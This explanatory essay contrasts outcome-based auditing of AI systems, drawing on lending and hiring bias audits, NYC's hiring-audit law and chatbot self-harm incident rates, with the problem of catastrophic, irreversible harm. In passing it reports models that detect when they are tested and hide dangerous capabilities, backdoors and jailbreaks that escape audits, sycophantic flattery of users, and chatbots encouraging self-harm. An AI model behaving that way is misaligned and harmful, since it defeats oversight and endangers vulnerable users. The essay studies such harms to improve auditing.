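# Measuring AI harms by their outcomes, and the problem of catastrophic and irreversible harm

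## The claim that harm can be measured without understanding the system

Lenders, employers and colleges use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to lend to, hire or admit. Far more people use general-purpose systems, which answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review on which more than 100 experts advised, puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more. Some of these systems hurt people, and two research communities study the problem. Researchers in AI ethics mainly study harms that systems already in use cause now, such as discrimination, while those in AI safety mainly study how to prevent severe accidents and misuse, including kinds that have not happened yet.

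The AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about how to determine how much harm a system does. Many people in AI ethics rely on outcome measurement, which means observing what happened to people, and how often, without examining how the system reached its outputs. This approach is attractive because nobody, including a large model's builders, can fully explain how the model arrives at a given answer, and such an explanation may never come. Many people in AI safety reply that outcome measurement works for some harms but fails for the worst ones.

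### A refused loan and a pandemic

Suppose a bank uses a model to score mortgage applications, the model gives a low score to a woman who would have repaid, and the bank turns her down. Most of what an investigator needs is on file: her application, the refusal, and the records of thousands of other applicants, including some with the same income and debts who got mortgages. A statistician can compare those records to find out whether the bank treats people like her worse than others, without examining how the model works. If the bank does treat them worse, it can change the model before the next applicants come in and offer her the loan.

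Suppose that someone with little training in biology uses a general-purpose model to fix laboratory steps that kept failing, and then releases a pathogen that starts a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is unclear how much the models add to the danger, because an attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

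Outcome measurement would give no warning of the first pandemic that a model helped to start, because the count of such pandemics would be zero until it happened. Investigators would then have to work out whether a model had helped. If the attacker had run an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on a private machine, no company would have a log of the conversation.

Such a pandemic would be a catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. It would also be irreversible, because nobody could restore the earlier state, whatever they learned from the pandemic. A harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. For example, a family that loses its only chance at a house because of a bad score may never get another, but the bank can still learn from that loss in time for later applicants.

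### O'Neil's advice to auditors

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA in 2016, argued bluntly for measuring outcomes in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She told auditors to stop trying to understand "how an algorithm thinks" and to "start testing whether an algorithm is causing meaningful harm to stakeholders". She was answering a paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues had argued that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which lets auditors see a system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

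Part of her reason is that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, while the people who set out to fix the problem find out where. On this view, a hospital algorithm fails its audit once the auditor shows that it shortchanges Black patients, and finding the faulty component is someone else's job. She also thinks auditors should not wait until they understand the system, because its programmers do not understand it either.

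O'Neil's black-box method requires little access to the model itself, but it uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated actual people. That data comes from the companies that deploy the system or from regulators who insist on it. Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot also has black-box access, but can learn almost nothing from it about who was harmed.

O'Neil, Appel and Tyner-Monroe (2024) extended the claim to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They offer their tools for any algorithm, including a flowchart in a government office, whether or not the people deploying it understand its inner workings. They argue that language models are hard to audit because people use them for so many purposes, and that technical complexity contributes little to the difficulty.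 They recommend auditing one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest.

For each use they draw up a table with a row for every group that the system affects and a column for every concern those groups raise. They judge each entry by how likely the harm is, how many people it would hit and how badly. (They label the gravest entries "existential risks", by which they mean grave harm to one group or a breach of a hard constraint; Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had used the term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

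The main example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association took down in May 2023 after screenshots showed it recommending calorie deficits. The table for Tessa lists visitors with an eating disorder in a separate row, because bad diet advice could trigger a relapse. An auditor needs to know something about eating disorders to recognize this risk, but doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case.

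O'Neil also wants monitoring to warn of danger in time to act. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, compares the monitoring of an AI system to an aircraft cockpit, with a dial for each way the system could fail and a redline on each dial. One hypothetical redline is that average student loan interest rates should differ by less than one percentage point across racial groups, after accounting for credit scores. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, uses the same dials and redlines and lists warning and intervening separately.

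The student-loan dial is a lagging indicator, which means it registers harm only after it has happened, in this case after borrowers have signed for their loans. A leading indicator changes before the harm happens and helps to predict it. O'Neil's dial can still protect next year's borrowers, because they will probably resemble this year's and the lender can fix the rates before they apply. This works only for harms that repeat, because the dial has to register one harm before anyone can use it to prevent another.

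### Three claims that people run together

"We can measure the harm" can mean any of these:

1. Harms are visible to humans.
2. Harms can be counted.
3. Counting harms is enough to govern the system that causes them.

Even in the loan case, the woman cannot see the whole harm herself. She knows that the bank refused her, but not that it accepted other people with the same finances. Only somebody who holds the other files can show her that. The harm is visible to humans in the sense that someone with the right records could see it.

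To calculate a harm rate, an investigator divides the number of harms by the exposure, which is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot harms 10 people in a million conversations one year and 20 people in four million the next. The number of people harmed doubles, but the harm rate falls from 10 per million conversations to 5. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this pattern in a case study of chatbots and self-harm, where estimated incidents rose but estimated use rose much faster. An investigator can calculate the rate without knowing how the chatbot works, but the company may be the only one with the data for both numbers.

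The claim that counting harms is enough to govern AI is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what people can do with a count and how soon. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) comes close to making it. The paper urges governments to focus on observable outcomes instead of speculative scenarios, to collect and publish cases of harm and benefit, and to refine their principles as the cases come in. This approach is sensible if there will be more cases to learn from.

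O'Neil's own position is more moderate. She counts testing before deployment among an auditor's jobs, and in the MIT Sloan Management Review article she and her co-authors recommend red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into bad behaviour. They concede that red teams cannot look for risks nobody has imagined, and that some models have begun to detect when they are being tested. They add that if a system's results are too inconsistent to measure, perhaps nobody should use it for that purpose. Arguments against the claim that counting harms is enough therefore do not refute O'Neil, though they do apply to much of what people say in her name.

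### The safety objection

Counting harms is not enough to govern a system that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, because after the first such harm it may be too late to act on the count. Counts also omit harms that people cannot see or cannot attribute to an AI system.

The point about timing is based on how other industries became safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that traditional high-risk industries learned incrementally from accidents, and that global or irreversible harms would remove the feedback that made this learning possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument about existential catastrophe. The argument does not require present harms to be small, and the paper accepts that AI already does documented harm to people.

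The objection does require a replacement for the count of victims. One candidate is the near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a DNA supplier's screening stops an order for a dangerous sequence from a customer coached by a chatbot, the count stays at zero, but anyone who hears of the case still learns a lot. Tests before release are another candidate, but the weakness of the count doesn't make them reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection.

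Acting without a count of harms is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can find leading indicators for a harm that has never happened and show that they are reliable.

### Neither camp is uniform

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model and manual checks to classify 3,555 papers by how much they engaged with the other field. It classified 95.4% as disengaged and found only 59 papers that seriously connected the two fields' problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of collaborations were within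 one field.

Yet Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed. This overstates the overlap, since a single paper with keywords from both fields was enough to count, but it still suggests that the two schools are not completely separate. Casper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate them.

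*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review that supports more ethics measurement, found that most existing measures assess a model or its output in isolation, with little documentation of how they relate to harms that users experienced. By O'Neil's standard, much of the field is therefore not yet measuring outcomes.

Both camps also face the same demand for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California bill, saying there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. When no harm has been recorded, there may be none, or nobody may have looked properly. Ethics researchers have had to make this point about bias for years.

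### From a harm to a remedy

Acting on a measured harm takes five steps. Each can fail because it depends on understanding the system, because it gets harder as systems grow more capable, or because it does not work for a harm that can happen only once.

1. Define the harm. Lenders treat a low credit score as a fair reason to refuse a mortgage. O'Neil and her co-authors point out that the scores long counted mortgage payments and ignored rent, which favours people who already own homes. Whether a lender may use such scores to explain away a racial gap is a question of ethics and policy, and no knowledge of the model settles it. A pandemic needs no such debate.

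2. Notice it. The refused applicant sees her own refusal and misses the pattern. Everyone notices a pandemic, some time after it has begun.

3. Trace it to a cause. The bank's records tie the refusal to the scoring system, and O'Neil can stop there, because she leaves the fault inside the model to engineers. After an outbreak, investigators would have to tell a pathogen made with a model's help from one made without it, or from a natural one.

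4. Count it. A bank makes thousands of comparable decisions, so a harm rate means something. For the pandemic, the exposure might run to billions of conversations and the number of harms to none or one.

5. Correct the system in time. The bank has until the next applicant. With the pandemic, the correction has to come before there is anything to count, and so it has to rest on some other kind of evidence.

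## Outcome audits: comparing how people were treated

An outcome audit checks recorded decisions for unequal or harmful treatment of the people they affected. An auditor can do one in a spreadsheet, and the arithmetic is the same whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network made the decisions.

### The arithmetic

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants get an interview, and an auditor wants to know whether the software treats two groups alike. The figures in this example are invented.

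1. Choose the people at risk. These are all the applicants whom the software could have turned down, including the ones who never heard back. Without the full list the auditor has no exposure and so no rate, which is the trouble with incident databases built from press reports.

2. Obtain the historical decisions. For each applicant the auditor needs to know the group and the result. In this case 60 of 200 applicants in one group got an interview, and 36 of 200 in the other.

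3. Compare the rates. They are 30% and 18%, and 18 divided by 30 is 0.6. By the four-fifths rule, the group with the lowest selection rate should get at least four-fifths (0.8) of the rate of the group with the highest, so the software falls well short. O'Neil and her co-authors explain in MIT Sloan Management Review that this is a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and not a law.

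4. Test the difference. Even fair software would produce some gap by luck. Overall, 96 of the 400 applicants got an interview, or 24%. If both groups really had that chance, the gap between them would have a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.043. The actual gap is 0.12, which is about 2.8 standard errors (z ≈ 2.8). Luck alone would produce a gap that big about once in 200 audits.

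5. Repeat. Applicants change and vendors update their software, so a pass this year may not hold next year.

The calculation uses four numbers: 60, 200, 36 and 200. The auditor doesn't need to know the model's size, training or reasoning, and would use the same formula if the employer switched to a model a thousand times larger. O'Neil's claim is correct for decisions like these.

An auditor who uses only the ratio or only the z-score can go wrong, because the ratio measures the size of a gap and the z-score helps show whether chance could explain it. If 15 of 50 applicants are accepted in one group and 9 of 50 in the other, the ratio is still 0.6, but z drops to 1.4 and the gap could reasonably be due to luck. With 6,000 of 20,000 against 5,800 of 20,000, z is about 2.2, though the rates differ by only one percentage point and the software easily passes the four-fifths rule. Colorado's draft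 rules for insurers, which O'Neil and her co-authors describe, address this by using both a test of chance (a p-value below 0.05) and a minimum gap in approval rates (more than 5 percentage points).

Repeated comparisons also make false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent comparisons on perfectly fair software, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Standard corrections exist, but they are harder to apply when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

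### An audit that depended on what counted as harm

An employer can defend a gap in rates by arguing that the groups differed in some way that matters for the job. A good audit therefore compares people who are alike in the relevant way. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

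The researchers studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the extra-help program, and it referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same score, so the finding did not depend on how doctors had counted diagnoses.

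To see how the gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black, though people often misread them as the percentage of Black patients who get help. The 46.5% is roughly an upper bound, because the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no program knows in advance.

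An auditor who defined harm as a mistaken forecast of spending would have found negligible bias in the same records. The researchers also compared the later costs of patients with equal scores, and the groups were nearly level: at the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But predicting spending accurately led the program to underestimate how sick Black patients were. They had been getting less care, so they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

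Fixing the program required knowing that its makers had trained it to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues knew this because their data included the program's objective, and they write that without such access researchers can only guess at mechanisms. They then trained their own versions. Among patients scored at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the program predicted cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted chronic conditions. With the manufacturer, they also tried a mix of the two targets, which removed more than 80% of the skew.

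This supports O'Neil's division of labour better than it supports her dismissal of understanding. The disparity was visible in the records without any knowledge of the program. To fix it, the engineers needed only a one-line description of what the program predicted, and didn't have to interpret the inside of a neural network.

### Casper and O'Neil, point by point

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave five reasons why black-box access falls short, and O'Neil answered each of them on mathbabe. They disagree partly because they have different auditors in mind. The auditor Casper and colleagues criticize makes up inputs and reads the outputs, while O'Neil's has more evidence, because it has the company's files. A lender's decision records arguably fall under what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box access", a separate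 category for things like training data, documentation and deployment details.

1. **Too many possible inputs.** Casper and colleagues say that nobody can try more than a sliver of what a system might receive, so auditors guess which inputs matter. They miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch its behaviour). O'Neil replies that her historical data spare her the guesswork. That is a strong answer for a lender with 100,000 decisions on file, and it depends entirely on those decisions. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no trace in the files.

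2. **Components that auditors cannot study separately.** A chatbot may consist of a model plus filters on what goes in and comes out, and an outsider cannot tell which part failed. O'Neil leaves that to the engineers. This reply needs no past decisions, although somebody must already have detected a fault for them to look for.

3. **Misleading results.** A system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them. O'Neil replies that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. Here they really disagree. Her reply is good if the auditor has many decisions, spread over time, about people who resemble the next applicants. If the system moves to a new use, earlier passes say little about what biased reasoning will do there.

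4. **Unreliable explanations.** Both sides distrust explanations that people construct from outside. Casper and colleagues note that when language models explain their own decisions, the explanations tend not to match how they reached them. They conclude that auditors should look inside. O'Neil's alternative, testing for harm, again takes recorded cases. It also gives nothing to the individual who wants to know why a bank refused her, and in the European Union she may have a legal right to be told.

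5. **Little help with repairs.** O'Neil accepts this and adds that an auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, with a motive to find problems, and especially fixable ones. The point holds with or without past decisions. Casper and colleagues warn, though, that developers who simply train a model on its bad outputs may leave the root of the problem in place, and then somebody has to notice when it comes back.

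O'Neil's points about who should do what therefore apply to any system, but an auditor can find out what she describes only if large numbers of people have already been through the system. An unreleased model would have no files for her to examine.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee a model's good behaviour without further assumptions. For example, a chatbot may flatter users by echoing their politics, and an outside tester trying to rule this out can only collect conversations in which it didn't happen. If an auditor examined the model's internal representations and could not tell from them whether a user had revealed liberal or conservative views, that would be stronger evidence, because a model cannot tailor its answers to information it does not represent. They admit that these methods are imperfect and that thoroughly analysing a large model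 is still an open problem. Many of their recommendations are more conventional, such as further training a model to see whether harmful abilities resurface, or reading the developer's own test results.

### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating the audit as a formal hypothesis test, mainly because this forces everyone to state in advance who bears the burden of proof.

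They write the requirement as a function g, which is zero or less when the system complies. For equal selection rates, g is the gap between the two groups' rates minus the largest gap the rule allows. If the rule allows 5 percentage points, the employer with rates of 30% and 18% has an estimated g of 12 − 5 = 7 points.

The auditor then has to choose a starting presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and keep to it unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The small employer with 15 of 50 and 9 of 50 also has an estimated g of 7 points, but the standard error of the gap is about 8.5 points, so the true gap could easily be under 5 points or far over it. These data are too weak to overturn either presumption, so with the same files the employer passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it does not.

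Cen and Alur show that the presumption also changes how companies behave. A company that passes by default has an incentive to hand over as little data as it can, because only data can overturn the presumption, while a company that fails by default has an incentive to hand over plenty. New York City's rules on hiring software call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which presumption applies. This omission matters because a test can reject a presumption with significance but can never confirm one. If the auditor presumes fairness and the software really is fair, collecting more data will not produce a significant result. A result that isn't significant shows only that the evidence was too weak to reject the presumption.

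On access, Cen and Alur take a position between the two camps. They doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access to check hiring rates, and they like that the same black-box test can be used when the developer replaces the model. But they want auditors to be able to ask the system their own questions, so that they can test it before deployment and get results that reflect only the software.

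Historical records reflect both the software's scores and the decisions of the people who used them. In the hospital study, 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the program were Black. Had the hospital picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so the doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues had both the scores and the final decisions, which an auditor needs to separate the doctors' effect from the software's.

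### Gaps in the files

Outcome audits can fail even for ordinary harms when records are incomplete. The most common gap is that many employers do not know their applicants' race, or know it only for those who chose to report it.

The employer in the earlier example interviewed 30% of the first group and 18% of the second. If 100 of the 200 people in the second group left the box for race blank, and 6 of those 100 got interviews, the auditor would count only the other 100, of whom 30 got interviews. Both groups would then have a rate of 30%, and the audit would show no disparity. Statisticians can sometimes estimate race from names and addresses, but Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules bar inferred data, so people who leave the box blank are excluded from the analysis. The rules allow invented test applicants when there is too little historical data, but they don't specify how to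 construct them, and different methods could give very different results.

Outcomes that nobody observes are a harder problem. An auditor may want to know whether qualified applicants in both groups had the same chance of an interview, which is closer to what most people mean by fairness than equal overall rates. Suppose 60 applicants in the first group and 36 in the second got interviews, and all of them turned out to be qualified. If 30 of the rejected applicants in the first group were also qualified, qualified people in that group had a 60 in 90 chance of an interview, or 67%. If 18 of the rejected applicants in the second group were qualified, the chance there was 36 in 54, also 67%. If 54 were qualified, it was 36 in 90, or 40%. The employer never interviewed the rejected applicants, so its records would be the same whether the second group's chance was 67% or 40%.

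A lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the hospital kept measuring patients' blood pressure and blood sugar whether or not they entered the program. They also checked that the program had not changed those measurements much. Few employers or banks have comparable data. They could accept a random sample of the people they would normally refuse and track how those people do, but that costs money, and regulators would have to require it.

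These gaps do not depend on how complex the software is, because a ten-line scoring rule would leave the same ones, and reading the rule would not fill them.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the ratios between them. The four-fifths rule uses the same calculation, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

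For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which is under 5% of employers for either document. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and that the city defined substantial assistance narrowly. The tool's output has to be the only factor in the decision, the most important one, or able to override the others. An employer who says that a recruiter weighs the score along with other factors can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

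Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every public audit they could find from the law's start to early November 2024. They found 116, in a city with a very large number of employers, and describe extensive difficulties in the search. *Auditing Work*, a study of the auditors themselves, puts part of the blame on industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of the tools covered, and part on the trouble auditors had getting data. O'Neil's method assumes that somebody can make the company hand over its files, but often nobody did so in New York.

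The city did little to find offenders. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants in those cases don't know that software screened them, so they rarely complain. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports two complaints in two years, and adds that only 3 of 12 test calls about the law reached the right office. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits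 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

New York tried a version of outcome audits in which employers decide whether they are covered, and for the first two years hardly anybody checked. The results therefore aren't evidence that outcome audits don't work. They do show that a countable harm can go uncounted for years, even when the method for counting it is decades old and the arithmetic is simple.

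### What happens when a system fails

In the United States, the main legal basis for acting on a bad ratio is disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended that. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Once applicants show that a selection method has a disparate impact, the employer has to show that the method is job-related and a business necessity. The doctrine suits outcome audits well because a plaintiff can start from the selection rates and need not prove what the employer intended or how its software reached its decisions.

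Federal support for disparate-impact liability has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it (Executive Order 14281). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII, and state and city laws remain in place. But applicants can expect less help from the EEOC, the source of the 0.8 rule of thumb, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has less to fear than before the order.

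Some critics on the ethics side think audits get too much attention. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of technology companies, argues that a market in audits has developed without agreement on what counts as harm, and that companies like audits because they can absorb them as a cost of doing business. It also cites O'Neil herself, who said she would never audit Facebook because the harms there were too diffuse and systemic for any simple template. A hiring tool makes a decision about each applicant, so an auditor can list the applicants and compare them. But a social media feed shows each user thousands of posts and never makes a decision that anyone could appeal, which leaves an auditor without an obvious list to start from or group to compare.

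## Counting harms across everyone who uses a system

Auditors of chatbots, like auditors of social media feeds, have no list of decisions to compare, so people who want to know how much harm chatbots do usually count reported incidents. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the ten months to October 2025 than in all of 2024.

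These figures could look the same if AI were becoming safer, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the record

Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that 10 in every million cause harm, and that 1% of the harms are recorded in a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 10 recorded incidents. The next year people have 300 million conversations, 5 in every million cause harm, and 2% of the harms are recorded because journalists have become interested. That makes 1,500 harms and 30 recorded incidents. Recorded incidents have tripled, while total harms have risen by half and the rate of harm per conversation has halved.

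For most AI systems, the public has no figures for harms or exposure, the two numbers needed to calculate a harm rate. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report collisions to the state, which also has records of the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these records to check how well press reports track the real risk. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months and an average reporting delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistical models of such data cannot determine risk on their own but can help a panel of experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

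For deepfake fraud they had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated exposure from the number of stars programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Stars measure how much programmers like a tool, which may have little to do with how many people a fraudster calls.

### A question with a denominator in it

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, proposes a way to use public sources to estimate harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a four-part question: for a given subject with a given opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in a given timeframe?

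In the main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who chose teenagers as the subject and suicides as the risk event would get a very different rate, so it helps to state these choices explicitly.

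The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings.
2. Combine several partial sources.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The trends then place the harm on one of four trajectories:

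| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain to judge, the harm is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues put cyberattacks and deepfake scams in this category because attackers don't disclose their activities and nobody reports failed attempts. An analyst who declines to classify a harm has at least identified the data that somebody needs to collect.

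### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source gives the number of US conversations about self-harm or the share that go badly. Mengesha and colleagues built both estimates from partial sources:

1. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, using company announcements and web-traffic data.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
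3. They multiplied by the share of conversations with a bad reply, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Over each full year, this gives:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply (harms) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

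The harm rate nearly halved while the total rose by two-thirds, an increase of 1.6 million bad conversations. This puts the case on the mitigating trajectory. Readers need both figures, because they would conclude from the total alone that chatbots had become more dangerous and would miss the additional bad conversations if they saw only the rate.

Yearly totals also hide when the change happened. The same assumptions give about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024, 31,000 of them bad, and about 365,000 a week in December 2025, 29,000 of them bad. So the weekly number of bad conversations must have climbed until the summer of 2025 and then fallen back to about its starting level, even though use had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

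They also assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In simulations with those margins, the case came out as mitigating 58.6% of the time, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%, which is weaker support than the table suggests.

A more basic problem is that the estimate counts bad replies, not injuries. Some of the people behind those 4 million conversations may have ignored the chatbot or called a friend, and others may have died. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the OECD compiles automatically from the news. After removing duplicates and general commentary, they found one actual US case of suicide or self-harm in 2024 and three in 2025. The true number of injuries in 2025 could be almost anywhere from three to millions.

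The fall in the harm rate is also less certain than it looks because OpenAI graded its own models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

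Mengesha and colleagues seem to have treated scores like these as the error rates of ordinary conversations. If errors are less common in ordinary conversations than in the tests, both of their totals are too high. OpenAI estimates that replies about self-harm that fall short of its standards became 65% less common in actual use. This gives some separate support for the direction of the trend, although the estimate, like the test scores, is a company's assessment of its own system.

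Applying OpenAI's scores to every other company's chatbots is also hard to justify. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so by the end a large minority of conversations were with products it had not graded. As of May 2026, Google had not released figures on how many Gemini users have such conversations. Platforms such as Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters that tend to agree with them, are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. An average across all chatbots could improve while outcomes for teenagers got worse.

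### What two companies found in their own logs

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

The figure of 1.2 million measures exposure, meaning the number of people to whom a bad reply from ChatGPT could do great damage. It does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help because of what the chatbot told them.

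The figure is unreliable even as a measure of exposure, because small error rates can greatly distort counts of rare cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 users in a million are suicidal. A detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would add 999 false alarms, so the company would report 1,899 cases, nearly twice the true number. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its announcement doesn't include the detector's error rates. The clinicians who graded the replies also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

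*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, came closer to measuring what happened to people. It searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". The paper defines this as a person holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or acting against their own values.

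A small Claude model first removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

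About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

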